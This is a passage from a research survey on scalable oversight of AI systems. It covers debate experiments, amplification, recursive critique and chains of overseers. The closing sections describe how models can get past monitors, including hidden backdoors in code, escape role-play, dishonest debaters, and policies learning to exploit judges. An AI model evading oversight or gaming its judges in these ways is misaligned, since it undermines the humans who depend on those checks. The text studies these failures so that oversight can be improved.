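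These proofs use a secret key to hide which answers the verifier will check. Goldwasser and Kalai prove that, under fairly general conditions, no fixed public checking rule can replace the key and still use few oracle queries. They offer a public alternative in which the oracle digitally signs each answer. Anyone can then verify the result without consulting the oracle, and the computation need not be robust. But the oracle has to produce and sign every answer the computation uses, which is easy for a database. If the oracle is an engineer, her work again grows with the task.

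### When the human verifier makes mistakes

The proofs by Chen and colleagues define a correct answer by human judgement, so a mistaken judgement counts as correct. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) makes the person the verifier and allows for mistakes in her checks. She questions one language model about a claim, accepts the claim once enough checks pass, and rejects it at the first failed check or when her budget runs out.

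Their guarantee needs a limit on how often a check can pass a false claim, whatever the model replies, and another on how often the person makes a mistake. Suppose that every check exposes a false claim with probability at least $d$, after allowing for her mistakes. The chance that a false claim passes $k$ checks is then at most $(1-d)^k$. A true claim passes with probability at least $r^k$, where $r$ is the chance that the model replies adequately and the person checks the reply correctly. The table shows what happens when she accepts at most 5% of false claims:

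| Chance of exposing a false claim per check | Checks needed | True claims accepted if $r=98\%$ | True claims accepted if $r=99.9\%$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5 | 90% | 99.5% |
| 10% | 29 | 56% | 97% |
| 1% | 299 | 0.2% | 74% |

The bottom row is a problem for robust computations that tolerate at most 1% false answers. A person who handles each check correctly 98% of the time could reject almost every true claim by the end of 299 checks. A prover that predicts the engineer's answers has the same problem, because the protocol by Guan and colleagues also rejects after one mismatch. If 99% of its predictions match her answers, an honest prover passes 76 checks only 47% of the time. Accepting a few mismatches would help if false claims produce noticeably more of them than honest mistakes do.

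Smaller checks may also be easier to carry out. Zhang and colleagues give the conditions under which a series of small checks meets both error limits, while one large check with the same total effort does not. In their example, five random checks of a matrix multiplication are enough, but repeating the whole multiplication by hand is too error-prone. The figures for mental effort in that example are assumptions. Their simulations used a second language model as the verifier, so they do not show how reliable people are.

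In a debate, the engineer's errors do not build up in this way, because she judges only one final point. But a dishonest claimant, unlike a prover facing random checks, can choose where to put its false figure. If the engineer would misjudge 5% of the million configurations, the claimant has more than 50,000 places where she might miss the error.

Some of the final points in a debate may also have no clear answer. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) gives the example of deciding how relevant an experiment is to whether an AI system is scheming. Most protocols assume that one person can judge such questions correctly, but experts may disagree. Breaking up the question still helps if the parts are easier to judge than the whole. According to the paper, it is an open question whether this holds for research on AI alignment.

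### Does trusted work have to grow with output?

These protocols contradict Liang's assumption that a person must inspect at least a fixed fraction of an AI system's output. In the counting debate, the engineer makes only one judgement, even if the number of configurations grows from a thousand to a billion. In a computation that tolerates 1% false answers, she makes the same 300 checks at any size. Her share of the total work therefore falls as the task grows, and the maximum gain allowed by Amdahl's law rises.

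In debate, untrusted systems do the work that the trusted part does not, and this is more work than an unchecked system would do. Designers may find it hard to reduce the trusted part further without learning more about the human judgements. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) presents a debate protocol and proves that it is instance-optimal unless designers assume further structure in those judgements. Instance-optimal roughly means that no other protocol does better on the particular problem at hand.

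For spot checks, a fixed $\varepsilon$ means that the number of tolerable errors grows with the task. If instead as few as eleven false answers can overturn a result, however large the task becomes, the engineer has to check about 24% of all the answers to have a 95% chance of finding one of the eleven, and her work is again proportional to the output. Debate can still reduce her work to one judgement, but only if the challenger can find one of the eleven.

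## Debate with human and model judges

The judge of a debate between language models, either a person or a weaker model, has to work out which answer is right from a transcript of arguments. In theory, the debate narrows a large question to one small point that the judge decides correctly, but this rarely happens in practice. Researchers have been measuring how well judges pick the right answer since 2018, and their conclusions depend heavily on what they compare debate with.

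### What debate has to beat

The simplest baseline for debate is a judge who answers alone. The other common baseline is consultancy, in which a single model argues for an answer and the judge decides whether to believe it. In the code example, the agent would explain why its own change is good, and nobody would argue against it.

Experimenters often make the consultant defend a wrong answer half the time, so a judge who always believes it scores 50%. In open consultancy, the consultant argues for whichever answer it considers correct. If it is right on 75% of questions, a judge who always believes it scores 75%. Open consultancy is therefore the harder baseline to beat, and it is closer to how people use AI models.

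### Experiments up to 2024

In the first test, by Irving and colleagues, the judge was the small classifier that identifies digits from only six pixels of an image. It was right 59.4% of the time when the pixels were chosen at random, and 88.9% of the time when two debating programs with access to the whole image took turns choosing them.

Later experiments used questions about long stories that the debaters could read and the judge could not. Early attempts with one or two rounds of debate did not significantly help human judges. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael et al., 2023) used skilled human debaters, and human judges reached 84% accuracy, compared with 74% for consultancy. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan et al., 2024) used language models as debaters. Model judges reached 76% accuracy, compared with 48% without help, and human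 judges reached 88%, compared with 60%.

In these experiments, debaters could help the judge just by quoting the hidden story. An engineer reviewing code can already see all of it but lacks time or skill. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) tested the two situations separately, using nine tasks with 128 questions each. Some tasks hid text from the judge, while in others, such as mathematics and science questions, the judge and debaters saw the same material.

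Debate beat consultancy with assigned answers both with and without hidden text. With hidden text, every judge except the weakest, Gemma 7B, also did better with a debate than alone, but giving the judge the text worked even better. Without hidden text, debate had almost no benefit over the judge alone. GPT-3.5 improved slightly, Gemini 1.0 Pro showed no significant change, and Gemma 7B and Gemini 1.5 Pro did worse with a debate than without one. Gemini 1.5 Pro was judging debates between copies of itself.

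Kenton and colleagues also let one debater choose its own side. Judges were much more likely than in open consultancy to notice when it chose wrongly, but somewhat less likely to believe it when it chose correctly. Cutting the debate from three rounds to one made no significant difference.

### A critic that may agree

In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) studied the harder situation, where the judge sees the whole problem and answer. One model, the proposer, writes a solution. A second model, the critic, explains why it agrees or disagrees with the solution. After two rounds of speeches, a weaker model from the same family judges whether the solution is correct.

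The experiments used 976 competitive programming problems, with solutions scored by hidden tests, and 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, which require inferring a rule from example grids and applying it to a new one. A post on the same project, *When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, June 2026), added more than 700 competition mathematics problems.

The score is macro-F1, which prevents a judge from doing well by always giving the more common verdict. For each verdict, "correct" or "incorrect", precision $P$ is the share of those verdicts that are right, and recall $R$ is the share of such solutions that the judge recognises. The score for that verdict is

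$$F_1=\frac{2PR}{P+R},$$

and macro-F1 is the average over the two verdicts. A judge that approved everything from a proposer with 60.8% correct solutions would have an accuracy of 60.8%, but a macro-F1 of only 0.378.

| Task | Debaters / judge | Solution only | Solution and its defence | Solution and critic's first message | Full debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro / 3 Flash | 0.719 | 0.766 | 0.896 | 0.906 |
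| Logic | Claude Opus 4.6 / 4.5 | 0.621 | 0.615 | 0.761 | 0.773 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B / 35B | 0.661 | 0.692 | 0.846 | 0.833 |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B / 20B | 0.789 | 0.777 | 0.773 | 0.791 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | 0.729 | 0.741 | 0.752 | 0.739 |
| Mathematics | Qwen3.5-122B / 35B | 0.641 | 0.535 | 0.709 | 0.690 |
| Mathematics | gpt-oss-120B / 20B | 0.750 | 0.682 | 0.727 | 0.746 |
| Mathematics | Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | 0.625 | 0.541 | 0.625 | 0.575 |

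Elasky and colleagues count five of the eight cases as successes, because full debate clearly beat open consultancy in them. Most of the benefit came from rejecting wrong solutions. With Gemini on the logic puzzles, for example, wrongful approvals fell from 18.3% of all verdicts to 8.3%.

The result looks weaker when debate is compared with the "solution only" column, in which the judge reads just the solution. Debate brought a sizeable gain over that baseline in four of eight cases. On mathematics, the gpt-oss judge scored 0.750 with the solution alone, 0.682 when it read the proposer's defence, and 0.746 with a debate, so debate only undid the harm from the one-sided defence.

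Julian Michael, who led the 2023 experiment with human debaters, raised two objections in the discussion below the post. One was that macro-F1 favours judges who divide their verdicts more evenly, and debate makes judges disagree with the proposer more often. Elasky and colleagues replied that, for the larger Qwen pair on code, random verdicts in the same proportions as the judge's would score 0.498 for debate and 0.487 for consultancy, so this effect accounts for only about one point of the 14-point gap between debate and consultancy. Plain accuracy also rose in all five successful cases, although by less than macro-F1: 11 points on the logic puzzles, 7.6 on code, and 2.5 and 5.0 on mathematics.

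Michael also objected that a critic who is free to agree is not an adversary. He called the set-up a "scaffolded grader", meaning an ordinary AI judge with some extra steps. Elasky and colleagues accept that their debates are not adversarial. Their results therefore support using independent critics but do not test debate theory's claim that competition between two systems brings out the truth.

### Testimony and leads

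Elasky and colleagues argue that debate helps only when the judge looks where a critic's message directs her, rather than weighing how convincing the message sounds.

One programming problem was to construct a tree with a given total of subtree sizes. The proposer's program failed six of ten hidden tests. Without a critic, the judge ran through the examples from the problem statement, checked some details unrelated to the fault, and approved the program. In the debate, the critic pointed out that the total for $n$ nodes must be at least $2n-1$, but the program accepted smaller totals. The judge worked out this limit itself, built a test case that neither debater had tried, and rejected the program.

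The gpt-oss judge handled a similar message very differently. A program printed 4 for the input zero, where the right answer was 1, and the critic named that input. The judge falsely replied that the code contained a special case for zero and approved the program with 99% confidence.

The researchers had Claude Opus review samples of correct verdicts and record whether the judge had done any checking of its own. In the three pairings from the paper where debate helped, judges checked in 78% to 100% of cases. The gpt-oss judge checked in 67% to 82% of cases without a critic, but in only 16% to 31% with one. The small Qwen judge checked in 61% to 67% of cases without a critic and 25% to 53% with one. No human verified these classifications, so the large drop for gpt-oss is more reliable than the exact percentages.

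The post contains evidence that even the successful judges relied heavily on the critic's testimony. For the larger Qwen pair on code, the judge's recall was 0.875 when the critic was right and 0.466 when it was wrong. Part of this gap probably arises because questions that mislead the critic are also harder for the judge. Still, the post concludes that much of the gain comes from the critic's better judgement and that the judge is likely "just rubber stamping". The judge's final score was also within three points of the critic's own in every successful pairing from the paper.

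A judge can carry out the steps of checking and still adopt the critic's conclusion. If the engineer's approvals just followed the critic's opinion, the critic would be the trusted component, regardless of how the company labeled it. Here the critic and the proposer were the same model, so they may well share errors, and critics endorsed wrong solutions in 7% to 20% of all cases.

### How capable does the judge have to be?

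The June post says debate helps once the judge is above a minimum level of capability, which differs between domains, while the earlier paper says a judge's raw capability does not predict which judges benefit. Both can be true if the minimum applies within one kind of task. On code, the judge that benefited could solve 65.2% of the problems alone, and the two that did not could solve 59.0% and 52.0%. On the logic puzzles, debate helped judges that could solve only 12.5% and 28.8% alone.

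Three judges are too few to locate a threshold on code, and gpt-oss counts as a failure there but as a success on mathematics. Elasky and colleagues propose a more direct test with two conditions. The critic must be better at telling right solutions from wrong ones than the judge is when reading the solution alone, and the judge must check what the critic claims. Neither condition held in the failed pairings on code. The critic was slightly worse than the judge for gpt-oss and 0.7 points better for the small Qwen pair. Because both conditions failed, the experiments cannot show which matters more, but a company can measure both on its own code before it pays for any debates.

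Debate can also help less when the judge is already strong. When the researchers replaced the 35-billion-parameter Qwen judge with the 122-billion-parameter model that was also debating, debate's lead over consultancy on code shrank from 0.140 to 0.033. Kenton's results follow the same pattern, with debate significantly outperforming the judge alone only for judges in the middle of the ability range. Debate seems most useful for a judge who can follow a specific objection but would not have found it.

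### When a little checking makes things worse

Telling judges to verify more does not always help. A small informal experiment staged debates about three fictional worlds, with one debater arguing for the truth and the other for a falsehood. The debaters had a page of facts about each world. The judge did not have the page, but could ask a fact-checker that had it a limited number of yes-or-no questions. The experiment ran 318 debates for each combination of judge and question limit (39 when the limit was twenty).

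| Questions allowed | Dishonest wins, 70-billion-parameter judge | Dishonest wins, 8-billion-parameter judge |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.9% | 18.6% |
| 1 | 8.8% | 21.4% |
| 2 | 9.4% | 26.1% |
| 5 | 5.3% | 23.0% |
| 20 | 0% | not tested |

About 60% of the larger judge's new mistakes came from the fact-checker wrongly rejecting true statements, which is mainly a fault in the checker. For instance, when asked whether the page said that someone had paid a penalty "without dispute", the fact-checker answered no, although the page mentioned the payment and did not mention any dispute. More worryingly, in about 80% of the smaller judge's new mistakes, the judge confirmed something true but irrelevant that the dishonest debater had said, and then trusted that debater on the main question.

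People make a similar mistake. *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments using questions that few participants could answer unaided, on law, medicine and the invented language Lojban. All participants knew that the AI model was usually but not always right.

In the first experiment, 192 people each answered four two-option questions. For each question, they guessed, talked to GPT-3.5 for as long as they liked, and answered again. The model's first answer was right on exactly three of the four. Half of the participants also read its arguments for both options before the conversation, much like a debate with one round. Accuracy rose from 55% before the conversation to 71% after it, still significantly below the 75% they would have scored by accepting the model's answers. Participants who read both arguments reached 73% and the others 69%, but the overall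 difference was not significant. The arguments did help on questions where the model was wrong, though the researchers had not planned that comparison.

The second experiment gave people far more time, about 20 minutes of online research per question. Each of 106 freelancers answered 48 questions after reading GPT-4's answer and reasoning and doing this research. Half of the freelancers also received a list, written by GPT-4, of points worth checking. Those with the list scored 73% and those without it scored 74%, while GPT-4's own answers were right 75% of the time, so roughly 1,700 hours of human checking did not make the answers more accurate.

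Participants became more confident in GPT-4's answer after their research, even when the answer was wrong. A bonus of $15 for each correct answer did not prevent this. Recchia and colleagues attribute the increase to confirmation bias, the tendency to seek and favour evidence for what one already believes. An AI answer usually contains many true details, and each one that a reader confirms makes the conclusion seem more credible.

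The experiment does not isolate this bias, because only ten people researched the same questions without seeing an AI answer. They averaged 73%, so seeing the answer did not obviously lower accuracy. Two of the ten scored 90% and 88%, better than all of the 106 others, while another two scored 50% and 58%. A group this small shows at most that working independently may suit some reviewers very well.

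Recchia and colleagues also reexamined experiments by Bowman and colleagues in which people working with a model had outperformed both people alone and the model alone. On the general-knowledge questions, participants who exchanged more than one message with the model were less likely to be right. They may have answered the questions they already knew and accepted the model's answers on the rest. A person who knows 20% of the answers, working with a model that is right on 75% of the others, would score $0.2+0.8\times0.75$, or 80%, without catching a single error. That advantage disappears once the model can correctly answer every question the person can.

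In the conference version of the study, Recchia and colleagues (2026) say that their null results cover only two simple protocols and reveal little about scalable oversight in general.

### Debaters who try to agree

If weak judges cannot settle an argument, the debaters might settle it themselves. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) borrows this idea from human mediation. Two models that disagree look for the crux, the premise or step that divides them. In each of up to five turns, a model can keep its answer or adopt the other's. The judge then reads the transcript and decides.

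The test used 620 difficult multiple-choice questions on which two strong models had given different answers, one of them right. The judges, GPT-4o-mini and Gemma-3-4B, were much weaker models.

| Method | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 19.6% |
| Debate | 49.2% |
| Both models argue separately | 57.0% |
| Collaborative resolution | 62.1% |
| Stronger model of each pair alone | 64.6% |

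Collaboration beat debate in ten of twelve combinations of models, judges and question sets, and the difference was statistically clear in eight. Exactly one of the two answers was right, so guessing would have scored 50%. These judges learned nothing from the debates beyond the two candidate answers.

But collaboration did not solve the judge's problem either. The two models agreed in at least 96% of cases, and the judge accepted the agreed answer 605 times out of 607, so accuracy depended almost entirely on whether that answer was correct. On average, the developer would have done slightly better by using the stronger model's original answer, if it knew which model was stronger.

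Jiang and colleagues assume that both models are trying to be accurate, and acknowledge that their method is as vulnerable as debate to a dishonest model. It might be more vulnerable, since a dishonest model only has to persuade the other model, and the judge then hears no opposing argument. The test also excludes questions on which both models started with the same wrong answer, so it cannot measure their shared errors. With stronger judges, the advantage reversed, and debate led by about three points for the one pair of models they tested. This fits the idea that opposing arguments help only when the judge is skilled enough.

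### More rounds or a better judge?

For the larger Qwen pair on code, Elasky and colleagues measured enough variations to compare the options directly. The weaker judge starts at 0.661 when it reads only the solution:

| Change | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|
| Add the proposer's defence | 0.692 |
| Give the judge simpler instructions | 0.746 |
| Use the stronger model as judge | 0.801 |
| Add the critic's first message | 0.846 |
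| Add the critic's first message and all later speeches | 0.833 |
| Use the stronger judge and add the critic's first message | 0.847 |

Extra rounds of debate raised the estimated cost of a verdict here from about 2 cents to 6, but across the successful pairings, the full debates led to the same verdicts as the critic's first message in 94% to 99% of cases. Adding a second consultant that wrote and defended its own solution hardly changed the score for this pair and significantly lowered it for the smaller Qwen pair.

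The benefit came from one competent, independent check of the solution, by either the critic or the judge. The critic gave the larger gain in this test, but part of that gain made up for poor instructions. The original instructions told the judge to distrust the proposer and find a failing input, and the weaker judge sometimes invented one. With simpler instructions, the critic's first message added 0.101 instead of 0.185. The simpler instructions made the gpt-oss judge worse, so the best prompt depends on the judge.

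Replacing the judge with a stronger model has a drawback that these scores don't measure. The stronger model also wrote the solutions, and the developer uses a weaker judge because they don't want to trust that model with the verdict. Using the stronger model as a critic lets the developer benefit from its ability while the judge still makes the decision, as long as the judge can check what the critic says. For an engineer with twelve minutes per change, one specific objection and the time to test it seem more useful than a long exchange.

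### From checkable questions to uncheckable ones

Almost all of this evidence comes from questions with known answers, but developers want to use debate on questions without them, such as whether a research plan is sound. Elasky and colleagues say their experiments do not test the hypothesis that results from the first kind of question carry over to the second.

One reason to doubt it is that the critics succeeded with objections the judge could check in a few steps. They named an input that broke the program or a cell that broke the pattern. An objection that an experiment has a hidden confounding factor may take weeks to check. A judge who cannot check it has to treat it as testimony, as judges did in the pairings where debate failed.

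Even answer keys can mislead. In early trials on BigCodeBench, a popular set of programming tasks, judges approved 90% of the solutions labelled wrong after a debate, compared with 30% when they saw only the solution. An AI-assisted review then found faults in the description or tests of 646 of the 1,140 tasks, so many of those solutions may have been reasonable. In pilot debates on mathematics, one critic endorsed a wrong final number, and another endorsed a right one without noticing that the proof skipped its most important step. A score based on final answers would count the second critic as a success. The paper left mathematics out for this reason. The researchers later corrected many of the answer labels, but the mathematics results in the June post still depend on final answers.

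The models in these experiments were also not trained against the judge. A policy rewarded for winning debates could learn which objections a particular judge accepts without checking, much as policies learn to exploit a reward model. The positive results therefore apply only to debates about checkable answers between models that were not trained this way. The failures probably apply more widely, since a judge who defers to a critic when a test takes a minute is unlikely to defer less when the test takes a month.

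## Recursive oversight and chains of overseers

A judge who cannot test a critic's objection herself could ask other AI systems for help, and then get help judging their work too. Researchers have developed this idea in two ways. In task division, a person splits a large question into smaller ones until she can judge each piece, so she can inspect any part of the work if she chooses to. In nested oversight, each accepted system oversees a stronger one, so near the top of the chain the only judge able to follow the work may be another AI.

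### Dividing a task until people can judge the parts

Suppose the engineer wants to know whether a code change is safe to release. She asks which data it touches, whether outsiders can reach that data and what happens if the new code crashes. Copies of an AI model answer these smaller questions, and she combines the answers into a verdict. Developers then train the model to predict her verdict directly, which makes it a better assistant for the next round. This is iterated amplification, which Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018) proposed in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*. If $H$ is the person and $X_k$ is the model after $k$ rounds, then

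$$X_{k+1}\approx \mathrm{Amplify}^{H}(X_k),$$

where $\mathrm{Amplify}^{H}(X_k)$ stands for the person working with several copies of $X_k$.

The starting model $X_0$ answers at random, so it gives the person no useful help at first and learns only from questions she can answer alone. Once it can answer those, she can handle slightly harder questions by splitting them into easy ones for the model to answer. If every question splits into five, a model trained for six rounds imitates a team that has answered 3,125 of the smallest questions, although the person never handled more than one split at a time.

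A second model learns to imitate how the human overseer divides questions and combines answers, then produces most of the training data, so she doesn't have to split every question herself. The amount of work she does depends on how many examples this model needs, much as the amount of labelling for a reward model depends on how many examples the reward model needs.

Christiano and colleagues tried amplification on five small algorithmic puzzles. In one, the model had to work out where an item in a list of 64 ends up after the same shuffle is applied, say, 40 times. This question can be divided into where the item is after 20 shuffles and where an item starting from that position is after 20 more. The five puzzles took between 6,000 and 24,000 examples of such divisions, whereas ordinary training on correct answers took tens of millions of examples. Amplification needed about twice as much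 computation per question.

A short program divided the tasks in these experiments, so they show little about whether people can divide real tasks. They do show that errors pass upwards. Answers at each level were slightly less accurate than those one level below, because an answer is right only if all the smaller answers behind it are right. Christiano and colleagues argue that the method can still work when division is inefficient, because the next model can learn something from ten copies working together even if they do only 10% better than one.

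Recursive reward modelling applies a similar idea to evaluating work. In *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) describe people training a first agent with a reward model based on their own judgements. That agent then helps them evaluate a harder task, and their assisted judgements train the reward model for the next agent. For example, an agent trained to find security holes could help the engineer judge a whole program.

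The proposal assumes that a reward model can learn people's intentions accurately enough, and that for many tasks it is easier to evaluate a result than to produce it. Leike and colleagues acknowledge that the second assumption can fail for yes-or-no questions, since checking a bare "yes" may take as much work as answering the question. They suggest asking for an explanation too, which is usually easier to evaluate than to write. They don't promise that the method will succeed, and aim only for confidence that new systems are more aligned than current ones.

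Even good feedback may not be enough. The survey *AI Alignment* (2023) notes that a reward model must be accurate in the situations the agent meets, and that people also need ways to inspect both the reward model and the agent for deceptive behaviour. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) describes a version of amplification that addresses the second need by having a person working with copies of the model also inspect the model itself whenever its training target changes.

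### Summarising whole books

In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021) at OpenAI tested task division by training GPT-3 to summarise entire novels. The model could read only about 1,500 words at a time and the training books averaged more than 100,000 words, so a fixed program cut each book into about 200 passages. The model summarised each passage, then summarised groups of 10 to 13 of those summaries, and continued until a single summary covered the book, which usually took four levels. At each level the model also saw some of its earlier summaries, which gave it a little context.

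Contractors wrote summaries for the model to imitate and compared pairs of its own summaries. The researchers trained a reward model on the comparisons and used it to further improve the model's summaries. A contractor needed more than 12 hours to read a full book and another hour to summarise it, over 50 times as long as one of the small tasks. In the time it took to collect about 100,000 written summaries and comparisons, contractors could have summarised at most 2,000 whole books.

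Dividing a book into passages would not have saved time by itself. A contractor took about 2.5 minutes to read a passage and four minutes to summarise it, so all 200 passages of one book would take almost 22 hours, compared with about 13 hours to read and summarise the book in one piece. The process saved time because the model trained on only a sample of the small tasks and did the rest itself. The model did about as well when it trained only on the first group of passages in each book and the summary that combined them. Once trained, it could summarise books of any length without further human work.

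Two contractors read each of 40 popular books published in 2020, wrote their own summaries and rated the model's on a seven-point scale. Just over 5% of the best model's summaries scored six and more than 15% scored five. Human summaries sometimes received these scores too, but on average the model's summaries were much worse than the human ones. They tended to list events without connecting them into a story.

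Summaries of whole books also got lower ratings than the summaries at any single level. During training, contractors compared each summary only with the text directly below it, so they could approve a faithful summary of a mistaken one. If each of the four levels preserves an important detail 90% of the time, the detail reaches the final summary only 66% of the time. Contractors also agreed less about which new summary was better when the lower-level summaries were confusing, so the training signal got worse at higher levels.

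Dividing the task caused some of the mistakes. In one passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, a man asks for the heroine's hand. The rest of the chapter makes clear that he wants a dance, but the model saw only the passage and reported a marriage proposal. Division can also lose a theme that builds through many small hints, since each hint may be too minor for a chapter summary. Similarly, a security hole can be spread across a program's files so that each file looks harmless.

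Wu and colleagues suggest letting reviewers look up the original text when a summary seems wrong, but their models could not read enough text to make this practical. Their tree of summaries still lets a reader trace a suspicious fact back to its source passage. A similar record would let the engineer inspect the few parts that matter without reading everything.

### Critiques of critiques

People can also oversee a task without splitting it up, by adding layers of criticism. In *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2025) suggest that judging a critique may be easier than writing one, just as judging an answer may be easier than producing it. Their procedure starts with two answers to a question. A critic compares them, gives reasons and states its own answer. Another critic then compares two such critiques, and further levels follow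 the same pattern.

Thirty-two people tried this on five tests with 64 multiple-choice questions each. A critique of critiques builds on two answers and two critiques, so it takes about as much work as five separate answers. The fair comparison is therefore a majority vote that uses the same amount of work:

| Test | One answer | Vote of five answers | Vote among critiques | Critique of critiques |
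|---|---|---|---|---|
| English reading | 49.1% | 55.8% | 60.8% | 60.9% |
| Mathematics | 66.3% | 81.8% | 86.6% | 90.6% |
| Chinese reading | 71.6% | 79.7% | 84.4% | 84.4% |
| Figure puzzles | 65.0% | 78.1% | 77.1% | 79.7% |
| Civil service exam | 69.7% | 83.6% | 84.9% | 85.9% |

Critiques of critiques were far more accurate than single answers, but much of that gain came from the extra work. Compared with a vote among ordinary critiques, critiques of critiques improved accuracy by more than one question (1.6 percentage points) on only two of the five tests. A third level raised accuracy further on the two tests that included it, to 67.2% in English and 93.8% in mathematics.

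The results were less encouraging when AI models wrote the answers and critiques. Human judges working alone answered 44% of difficult mathematics questions correctly. They got 69% right after comparing two answers from Qwen2.5-72B, 70% after reading its critiques, and 66% at the third level, after reading its critiques of critiques. With the smaller Qwen2.5-7B, accuracy also fell slightly at the third level, both in mathematics and on a test for English majors. On the English test, people scored 64.1% at the third level, slightly below the model's own 64.8% at the second level.

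Chance could explain these small differences, but they don't support the idea that each further level makes AI work easier to judge. Wen and colleagues also found that current models were weak at higher-order criticism when they judged one another without people. None of the critics in these experiments was trying to mislead anyone.

The method saves the trusted humans little time. People spent about 23 minutes on each mathematics question when they answered alone and between 17 and 25 minutes when they judged AI critiques. They were more accurate with the critiques, but a person still had to work on every question, so the total human work grows with the number of questions unless developers use the verdicts as training labels.

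### When each accepted system oversees a stronger one

Suppose a company has long relied on model A. In nested oversight, A examines a stronger model, B. If B passes, it becomes a trusted component and examines a still stronger model, C. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) estimate how often such a chain would succeed.

They treat each examination as a game between an overseer and a system that tries to get past it, and rate the players with the Elo system from chess. If the overseer has rating $E_G$ and the other system $E_H$, the overseer wins with probability

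$$p=\frac{1}{1+10^{(E_H-E_G)/400}}.$$

Each model gets one rating for overseeing and another for evading oversight, because it may be much better at one than the other. Equal ratings give each side an even chance of winning, and a 400-point lead gives the higher-rated side a 91% chance.

The researchers then relate these ratings to general ability $g$. They measure general ability with Chatbot Arena, a public ranking based on people's votes between chatbot replies. Their formula for skill at a particular game is

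$$E(g)=\begin{cases}E_1 & \text{if } g\le g_1\\ E_1+\alpha(g-g_1) & \text{if } g_1<g<g_2\\ E_2 & \text{if } g\ge g_2.\end{cases}$$

A model with general ability below $g_1$ is too weak to play sensibly, and one above $g_2$ already plays as well as the game allows. Between these thresholds, skill rises linearly with general ability, with slope $\alpha$. Models showed roughly this pattern in a simple counting game where they wrote programs to play against each other.

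A chain succeeds only if every overseer in it wins, so the probability of success with $n$ steps is the product

$$p(n)=p_1\times p_2\times\cdots\times p_n.$$

The simplest case is one where general ability helps both sides equally, with a slope of 1. Let $G$ be the gap in general ability between the first overseer and the final system. Let $D$ be the domain gap, which is the final system's rating at evading oversight minus the first overseer's rating at overseeing. If the steps are equally large, the formula becomes

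$$p(n)=\left(1+10^{(D-G+G/n)/400}\right)^{-n}.$$

Take a general gap of 400 points and a domain gap of 0:

| Steps | Chance that one step succeeds | Chance that the whole chain succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 76% | 58% |
| 3 | 82% | 56% |
| 4 | 85% | 52% |
| 10 | 89% | 31% |

Smaller steps are easier to oversee, but more of them have to succeed. In this example, an overseer has a 400-point advantage over a system of its own general ability and beats it 91% of the time. Making the steps smaller therefore can't reduce the risk of failure at each step below about 9%, and a long chain will almost certainly fail at one of them.

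Chains help much more when the game strongly favours the overseer. With a general gap of 2,000 and a domain gap of 500, a single step succeeds 5% of the time, but ten steps succeed 99.4% of the time. In that example, an overseer would lose only about one game in 5,600 to a system of equal general ability. For games that favour the overseer this strongly, Engels and colleagues derive that the best number of steps for a general gap of $G$ is about $G\ln(10)/400$, or one step for every 174 points. If the overseer has no advantage at equal ability, dividing the gap into more steps makes success less likely. With both gaps at 400, one step succeeds 9% of the time and two steps succeed 6% of the time.

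### What the four games suggest

Engels and colleagues measured ratings in four games and used the fitted lines to estimate how well the best chain would do at a general gap of 400 points:

| Game | The overseer's task | Estimated success |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Pick the debater who is defending the right answer | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Find the one hostile player in a group of six | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Detect a hidden malicious function in a program | 10.0% |
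| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping in a fictional company | 9.4% |

The Debate figure looks much better than the others partly because a judge who picks a side at random would be right half the time. The slopes are more encouraging. More capable judges did better on the main set of questions, while more capable debaters gained no advantage. In Backdoor Code, general ability helped the attacker more than the overseer because stronger attackers more often produced backdoors that worked at all. Working backdoors from stronger models were no harder to detect.

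All four estimates fall far short of the safety standards for other dangerous technologies. The paper mentions the American target for nuclear reactors, which is a chance of core damage below one in 10,000 per year. Repeated use adds to the risk. If a company ran one chain a year with a 10% risk of losing control each time, the chance that it had lost control would reach 50% after about six and a half years.

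The percentages are too uncertain to use as forecasts. The 14 models in the study spanned only 274 points of general ability, so estimates for a 400-point gap require extending the fitted lines beyond the data. The strongest model was a version of GPT-4o from early 2025, and newer models may follow different lines. Engels and colleagues point out that the models were only prompted to deceive, and a model trained to deceive may be better at it. Role-playing an escape is different from carrying one out, and many of the backdoors would have been obvious to a person. Chatbot Arena scores are also an imperfect measure of general ability.

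Their most important limitation is that they measured single steps and multiplied the results as if the steps were independent. In a real chain, success at one step could make success at the next more or less likely. Suppose three steps each succeed 82% of the time. If they were independent, 56% of chains would succeed. If the same weakness caused every failure, the failures would fall in the same chains, and up to 82% of chains could succeed. But a model that passes its examination may have picked up a subtle fault that makes it a worse overseer. The next step would then be harder than the single-step measurements suggest, and fewer than 56% of chains might succeed.

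### Why later checkers cannot repair an earlier link

A final human reviewer limits a system's speed, as Amdahl's law describes, but can still overrule earlier checkers. In a chain of overseers, each decision determines who makes the next one. If model A wrongly accepts model B, B's verdict on model C counts as trusted, and no later overseer is assigned to check that verdict.

Adding checkers to a link can strengthen that link, but not the ones before it. Suppose a chain has three links that each succeed 82% of the time. If the company added enough good checkers to the second and third links that they never failed, the whole chain would still succeed only 82% of the time, because the first link would be no more reliable. The extra checkers may not even help with the second link if model B chooses them or interprets their reports.

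The company also cannot speed up the chain by running the links in parallel, because model B cannot serve as a trusted overseer until model A has accepted it, and model C has to wait for both decisions. Ten engineers could examine ten code changes at once, but they would have to work through ten successive links in order.

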